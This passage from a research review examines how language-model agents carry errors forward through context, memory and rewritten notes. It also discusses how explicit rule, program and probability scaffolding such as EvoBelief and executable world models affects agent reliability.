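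Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new solutions were still structurally closer to the faulty draft than solutions written from scratch were. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

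This probably differs from the running total because a model can ignore old sums but has to read a draft to verify it. An agent repairing a program is usually more like the model verifying a draft, because its failed fixes are still in view. Some of those fixes contain useful evidence, such as a cause the agent has ruled out. For the weaker models, a fresh attempt with a short note of that evidence may work better than another revision, though Cheng and colleagues found that filtering or rewriting the drafts only partly restored accuracy.

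Self-conditioning may also be common in realistic tasks, but the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs and estimated that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 48 per cent of cases in ALFWorld, 33 per cent in WebShop and 20 per cent in GAIA, a set of research questions. An agent that repeats a mistake may have held the same false belief throughout, so these figures can't separate self-conditioning from ordinary failure to update.

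### A counter that stays wrong

An error can persist without making new errors more likely. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and identify whether the record was a duplicate, all without writing out its reasoning. Its earlier answers stayed in the context. Over 20 runs, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps.

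Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that its counter was too high by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. The error neither grew nor shrank, which corresponds to an L of 1 in the rollout formula. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark every later step as correct, because the counter still goes up by one. When each new message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

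Irrelevant text caused the same kind of failure without any tampering. When Serval added a block of it before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two machines 63 per cent of the counts were wrong. The added text had little or no effect on arithmetic on the current record. In a later experiment with the same kind of text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none when an exact count came before every message. Of the 15 runs that received a single reminder after the first error, five never recovered and four recovered but went wrong again.

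A harness designer can't assume that useful text is harmless either. A list of the records already seen reduced duplicate errors by about three-quarters on one machine, but it also broke the counter in every run. Serval tested these changes on only one small model, though its undisturbed runs also included other Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The task was artificial, and the reminders came from a program that always had the right count. A real harness can give correct reminders of how many files have been processed, because ordinary code can count them, but not of what causes a bug.

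### Errors in long-term memory

Mistakes outlast a session when the harness saves them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks and use them as examples. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern the paper calls experience-following. This helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the harness may then save the new mistake as another example.

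The study compared four ways of managing memory, mostly with GPT-4o mini. The table gives success rates for agents that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks.

| What the harness stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
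| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. To test whether bad records were the cause, the researchers ran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. This version did better than the ordinary one, and its lead grew over time when the harness stored everything or relied on the language-model judge.

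Suppose an agent with no bad records in its memory fails 10 per cent of its tasks, and every percentage point of bad records adds 0.8 points to that rate. If the harness saves every task, failures add bad records, which cause more failures, and the failure rate rises towards 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 50 per cent, as the memory grows. A filter that keeps out nine failures in ten holds the rate at about 11 per cent. The filter can be imperfect, but it needs information that the agent lacks. The best results in the table used known answers as a stand-in for a human reviewer, and most deployed agents have neither known answers nor a reviewer.

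The quality of the judge matters again when the harness deletes records. Removing those that had repeatedly led to poor results raised accuracy on health records from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent when the judge knew the answers. With a language model as judge, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because it also removed good examples. (Deletion has a separate use for memories that were right and became outdated.)

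An agent can destroy its notes by rewriting them, even if every entry is correct. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent on AppWorld that rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite shrank them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved without notes. This is a single case, and the full notes had raised accuracy by only three percentage points, but an agent that rewrites all its notes runs this risk at every step.

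Zhang and colleagues store notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or did harm. The language model proposes small changes, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can erase the other notes. A false note can still remain in the list until its count reveals it.

### What newer models have improved

Independent slips are the kind of error that recent models have reduced most. In another version of the running-total task, the model received all the words in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than six words. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 words and GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed 2,176 at least 80 per cent of the time. If slips were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected slip in 10,000 steps.

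Specialised training has reduced rollout error more than better general models have. Given three examples, GPT-5 predicted the next state in ALFWorld correctly 67 per cent of the time, far less often than the fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The seven leading models that Liu and colleagues tested also did badly when an action changed several things at once, at least without extended reasoning. Agents that act in the real environment can mostly avoid rollout error by observing the actual state after each action.

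Whether stronger models handle errors in the record better depends on where the record is kept. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, and wrong drafts did little harm to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But *Experience Rot* reports that models from 2026 still copied outdated calls from their own earlier tasks, which were saved as experience. A better model may notice more false entries in its memory, but it can't recover notes that an earlier rewrite deleted.

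## World models that agents can test and revise

An agent can find out that a belief is wrong only if the belief predicts something definite, and language-model agents rarely write such predictions down. Several research groups have therefore expressed part of the world model as rules, programs or explicit probabilities, instead of leaving it implicit in the network's reasoning, so that code can compare its predictions with what happened. Some of these designs help a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether the most capable models still need them.

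### From a surprise to a trusted rule

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) gives an agent two records. One holds the situation state, such as what the agent is carrying, and resets with each task. The other holds rules about the environment's dynamics and carries over from task to task. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Every rule has the form

C and A ⇒ Y,

which means that when condition C holds, action A produces the observable outcome Y. The agent can test such a rule by bringing about C, doing A and looking for Y.

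Before each action, the language model predicts the result. If the observation contradicts the prediction, EvoBelief forms hypotheses about the cause. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that heats a compound to 100 °C, expecting it to remain stable up to 120 °C, and finds that it has decomposed. The temperature, the heating time or the vessel may be the cause, so the agent can keep all three as competing hypotheses. The agent can also form a hypothesis when no observation has contradicted its prediction, if it lacks a fact that would change its next action.

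The event that suggested a hypothesis doesn't count as evidence for it. The agent can get evidence from an ordinary task that happens to test the hypothesis, or from an experiment. Experiments use up actions that the task needs, so the agent runs one only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead it to different actions. It decides in advance which results would support or refute each rival hypothesis. A result that every rival predicted supports none of them, and a test is inconclusive if the condition it required never held.

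In most environments, a hypothesis can't guide the agent's ordinary actions until it has succeeded in at least two tasks with different objects. At least one of those successes must not depend on any decision the hypothesis influenced. This guards against the mistake of the shop owner described earlier, who kept confirming a false model by charging a price based on it.

After a counterexample, EvoBelief narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence is left to pass the threshold, it demotes the rule, which means it stops using the rule but keeps the evidence in case more support arrives. If repeated counterexamples leave no support, it retires the rule.

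Ordinary code enforces these steps, and the model that drafts the actions is never given the rules. The code checks each draft against them and may carry out a different action instead. This prevents the agent from ignoring a rule the way many agents ignored the evidence in their context.

### The mug and the fridge

Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a "frozen world model", an agent with the same language model and predictions but no learned rules. They describe a run of a household task in ALFWorld, putting a cool mug in a cabinet. The frozen agent was holding the mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge, and predicted that the command to cool the mug with the fridge would work. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent had not recovered when its 50 decisions ran out.

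Five tasks earlier, while handling bread, EvoBelief had formed the rule that an object cools only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge. It had confirmed the rule on a lettuce. The code therefore predicted that the command would fail and sent the agent to the fridge first, and the agent completed the task in ten decisions.

The trace is a clear example but may not be typical. In a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, rules changed 304 of the agent's decisions. Of these, 221 fell under the rule that going to a container reveals its contents, and only three fell under the cooling rule. A walk to the fridge probably counts under one of the rules about going somewhere, so the count of three may understate the cooling rule's effect. Still, a good part of the benefit may have come from searching the kitchen more persistently.

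### Results when the rules stay the same

The table gives success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks, each attempted once. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from Anthropic. "Memory" means the agent also received up to four records of similar steps from earlier tasks. WorldEvolver is a rival design that also learns from wrong predictions.

| Agent | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with memory | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with memory |
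|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (ReAct) | 34% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| Frozen world model | 43% | 57% | 45% | 55% |
| WorldEvolver | 35% | 59% | 62% | 72% |
| EvoBelief | 66% | 69% | 76% | 77% |

EvoBelief needed only eight to ten rules for this, and more than 80 per cent of the decisions made under a rule were in a different kind of task from the one where the rule first passed the threshold.

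Part of the gain comes from carrying information between tasks, which the frozen world model couldn't do. With Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief's lead over the frozen world model fell from 24 points to 11 once both agents had memory. With GPT-5.4 and memory, EvoBelief led WorldEvolver by 4.5 points, which is not statistically significant. On ScienceWorld, EvoBelief beat the frozen world model by 13 to 21 points, but its lead over WorldEvolver was not statistically significant in any of the four settings.

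### When the working key changes

An unannounced change is a harder test for a world model. Wang and colleagues used MiniGrid, a simple grid world, where the agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue one works for the first 20 episodes, then only the green one does, and the agent isn't told about the switch. Two versions of the environment add a requirement that a language model wouldn't expect.

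| Added requirement | Frozen world model, before and after the change | WorldEvolver, before and after | EvoBelief, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| The key only unlocks the door, which then needs an empty-handed push | 2%, 0% | 7%, 17% | 78%, 82% |
| None | 48%, 50% | 20%, 27% | 83%, 78% |

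EvoBelief did better after the change in the first row because only the key had changed and the agent could reuse everything else it had learned. It had also done most of its basic experiments in the early episodes. The other agents' near-zero scores partly reflect the test's design, because Wang and colleagues built those two versions so that no agent would find the solution by chance within 24 steps.

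One run shows how EvoBelief revises its rules. In episode 5, an experiment confirmed that the blue key opens the door. But the same episode also refuted this rule, because it ignored whether the door was already open, and EvoBelief retired it. A better rule from episode 6 held until the change, then failed in episodes 21 and 22, which led EvoBelief to set aside the old evidence. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed the rule for the green key.

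The first two rows of the table come from layouts that the researchers used while building the system. On new layouts, EvoBelief succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes and the frozen world model in 1 per cent. With all the colours and room names swapped, the figures were 81 and 7 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on familiar names.

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. Success fell to 0.4 per cent without experiments, and to the same level when the planner had no learned rules. More surprisingly, a version that learned and tested rules but never acted on them still succeeded in 57 per cent of episodes, compared with 70 per cent for the full system. Experiments alone produced much of the success, since an agent that tries an untested key may also open the door and walk through it. They also supply the excitation, or variation in actions, that a controller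 at its set point lacks.

Removing the threshold for trusting a rule made almost no difference (68 per cent against 70), which the researchers report as a null result. That makes sense in a world where actions never fail at random, because a single clean success is nearly conclusive evidence that a rule is correct.

The threshold might matter more in a noisy world, but counting successes and failures would work badly there. Suppose the right key fails on one try in ten, and the agent discards the evidence for it after two failures in separate episodes. Over 20 episodes with one try each, the agent would have a 61 per cent chance of abandoning a true rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would need statistical tests instead of counts if outcomes were random.

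### Finding the law of a reactor

DiscoveryWorld, a simulated laboratory, gave EvoBelief something that no language model could know in advance. In its Reactor Lab tasks, the agent must tune a reactor to within 2 hertz of a frequency that depends on some property of a crystal. Code fits rival formulas to the agent's measurements, and the agent accepts one only if it correctly predicts the frequency for a crystal left out of the fitting. In one task, the surviving formula was

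frequency = 105.00 × temperature + 95.96.

For a new crystal with a reading of 17.81, it predicted 1,966.05 hertz, and the reactor started at that setting.

EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 tasks at the normal level (83 per cent) and 7 of 12 at the harder level (58 per cent), where the formulas were quadratic. The ordinary agent, WorldEvolver and the benchmark's own hypothesis-forming agent completed none. Code that fits curves is a large advantage in a task like this, so the gap is weaker evidence about revising beliefs in general. EvoBelief failed to find the law in all five tasks where the relevant reading contained random background radiation, but solved 17 of the other 19.

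Another set of tasks, about plant nutrients, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as evidence. A pilot version of the system found the right rule for which nutrients make a seed grow, but retired it after nothing grew on a patch of soil that may have had no seed in it. The researchers changed the system so that missing growth counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited. In the final tests, the new version put off judgement on 35 such observations that the pilot would have treated as refutations. But people had to make that correction, and they also supplied the vocabulary for conditions and outcomes in each environment. The agent can't form rules about things the vocabulary has no word for, such as a bolt.

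### Programs that must reproduce the past

Code can express a wider range of world models. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a Python simulator of each ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it. Rodionov prompted the agent to run a verifier after each edit. The verifier replayed the agent's earlier attempts in the simulator and compared the predicted screens with the recorded ones. The agent also wrote a planner to try out moves in the simulator, where they didn't count towards the score.

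A second program carried out the plan. It made one move at a time in the real game, compared each result with the simulator's prediction, and stopped at the first difference. In May 2026 this agent scored 58.1 per cent on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and completed 15 of them. With GPT-5.4 it scored 41.3 per cent and completed eight.

Many different programs can pass the verifier by fitting everything seen so far. A lookup table of recorded screens would pass but predict nothing new, much like the fake C compiler described earlier. Rodionov therefore had the agent repeatedly simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. This makes memorised answers less likely, but even the simplest program that fits every move so far may still be wrong about the next one.

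He suspected that some of the worst games went wrong because the agent settled on one false model and kept refining it. Replaying old moves can't prevent this if the false model fits them all, but experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses, like EvoBelief's, might.

### Taking the program away

Two months later, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested which parts of a simpler version of this agent mattered. The first variant only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to simplify it regularly, and the fourth had to make it reproduce every recorded screen exactly. All four could run Python at any time and kept the whole conversation during a game. The last two rows come from a follow-up with some changes to the harness.

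| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified | Cost of verified version relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 3.3 times |
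| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% | 3.4 times |

Requiring a program by itself lowered the score in three of four settings, perhaps because the agent spent effort on the simulator that it could have spent on the game. The verified version scored highest in every setting, but increasing the reasoning effort was sometimes more cost-effective. With GPT-5.5, the text version at extra high effort beat the verified version at high effort, 72.5 to 65.6, at a third of the cost.

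At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels given only a text description, using 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov concludes that the three requirements are unnecessary for this model on these games.

Each variant played each game only once, so one game can shift the average a lot. On one game, the verified version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.8 per cent, while the text version scored 90.6. That game moved the average by 3.4 points, more than the difference between the two versions in that row. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included the games. The verified version also received ready-made templates and tools, so its lead may not come from the replay test alone.

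### Rules without a trial period

Two earlier systems let a rule influence the agent without first requiring support from new cases. In one of them, *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts whether each action will succeed, then proposes rules based on what happened. The system turns the rules into code that overrides the model's later predictions. To keep the list short, it repeatedly picks the rule that corrects the most remaining prediction errors.

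The published criterion counts the errors a rule corrects but not the correct predictions it makes wrong. Taken literally, it would favour a rule that crafting always fails if the model had predicted success too often. The system also scores rules on the same kind of recorded experience that suggested them, so it can mistake a coincidence for a general rule.

WALL-E 2.0 still reached 98 per cent on ALFWorld after four rounds of learning, although Wang and colleagues note that it can't be compared directly with EvoBelief because it used a different procedure and model. In Mars, a Minecraft-like game with altered rules, Zhou and colleagues compared WALL-E 2.0 with IfR, which keeps its rules as text. When only the survival rules changed, so that cows could shoot arrows, WALL-E 2.0 earned an average reward of 13.8 and IfR earned 7.7. When two kinds of rule changed together, WALL-E 2.0 did slightly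 worse than IfR in all three combinations. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their rule format can't express more complicated mechanics.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that keeps two kinds of memory. One stores past steps, and the system retrieves those whose actions share the most words with the action the agent is considering. The other stores rules that a language model writes when a prediction turns out wrong. The system also hides a prediction from the agent if the model gave its words a low average probability. A wrong prediction, such as that a locked door will open, can still reach the agent if the model gave its words a high probability.

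Each rule in WorldEvolver starts with a score of 1 and stays in use while its score is positive. An observation that supports the rule raises the score by 1 divided by the number of rules, and one that contradicts it lowers the score by the same amount. With 50 rules, a new rule therefore stays in use until contradictions outnumber confirmations by 50. This very low gain may be one reason WorldEvolver adapted poorly in MiniGrid, but it can't be the only one, because the system also failed there before the key changed.

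### Calculated and stated probabilities

None of these systems keeps a proper probability for each possibility, which a noisy environment requires. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program to do this. The program runs the Bayes filter described earlier and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. Two histories that justify the same belief therefore give the model the same input.

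The test used a classic problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses the agent 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. A second matching reading raises the probability of being right to 97 per cent and the average value to about +6.7, so listening a second time is worth the lost point.

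GPT-4o always opened a door after the first reading, even when it kept a written summary of its beliefs, and chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. With the calculated probabilities, it listened more and won 38. The size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o won only 21 of 25 games in another run with the same set-up. On a larger task about breaking into a computer network, the scores didn't differ clearly, although the paper's abstract reports an improvement on both tasks.

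The larger limitation is that someone has to supply the filter with the possible situations and the reliability of every observation. If none of those situations includes a bolt on the cellar door, the filter can't infer that the door is bolted, even if its calculations are correct.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which the agent supplies both the hypotheses and their probabilities. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. The software lets it declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. Every change stays on record, so a researcher can look up which result changed which probability.

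Nothing checks that a belief moved by the right amount, though. In one case the agent lowered a hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16, which is correct only if the result was about 2.8 times as likely under a false hypothesis as under a true one. The agent also certifies its own evidence. Across three research tasks about crystal structures, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 fell below 0.5, either because the agent chose those hypotheses well or because it never tested them hard.

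Takahara and Mizoguchi found that an ordinary planning agent spent 83 per cent of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while their agent went through the whole cycle. This result was almost guaranteed, because they counted a belief update whenever their agent changed a number in the register, and the planning agent had no register. They did not test whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

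### Better scaffolding or better models

The argument against this kind of surrounding software, which researchers often call scaffolding, is that the language model matters far more. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in their scientific tasks to the choice of harness. In Rodionov's comparison, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by about 24 points at either level of effort, while the full set of requirements added between 2 and 13 points over plain text. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that did little more than preserve its reasoning and its record of the game.

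Scaffolding doesn't make up for a weak model, either, and Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that this is true of their protocol. They tested it with three models, and the number of hypotheses per run fell from 14.7 with GPT-5.5 to 4.0 with the much older GPT-4.1. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

But the evidence doesn't show that the benefit disappears as models improve. EvoBelief's lead over the frozen world model on ALFWorld was larger with GPT-5.4 (31 points) than with Haiku 4.5 (24 points). In Rodionov's results, the verified version's lead over the text version shrank from 13 points with GPT-5.4 to 3 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, but it grew from 22 to 69 per cent of the points that the text version missed. A user who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time may care more about that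 percentage, although the 69 per cent figure comes from single runs that scored close to the maximum.

Stronger models will probably take over the reasoning in these designs, such as proposing rival explanations or deciding when a simulator is worth writing. Astra already wrote its own program to compare predictions with observations when it had the tools. Training may also help, as the belief-tracking rewards in BeliefTrack did. But a model can't deduce which key a locksmith fitted yesterday, however intelligent it is, so some software still has to store that fact between sessions.

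A plain text file might be enough for that storage. Rodionov's text version used one and did nearly as well as the verified version in games whose rules never change. Notes are less reliable when the world does change, and the agents in *Experience Rot* trusted theirs for too long. EvoBelief links each rule to the observations behind it, so two failures are enough to overturn a rule with many successes. This seems the best remaining argument for scaffolding, but the evidence comes mainly from MiniGrid tests that used a small model and baselines that could hardly play. Nobody seems to have compared EvoBelief with a leading model that keeps its own notes.

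Explicit records also let people see why an agent believes something, which is useful even if the records don't improve its score. How much people can rely on the records depends on whether they control the agent's actions. EvoBelief's code acts on the recorded rules, so the record explains those actions. The agent in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol only states its probabilities, and language models' stated beliefs have often differed from the beliefs that probes found inside the models.
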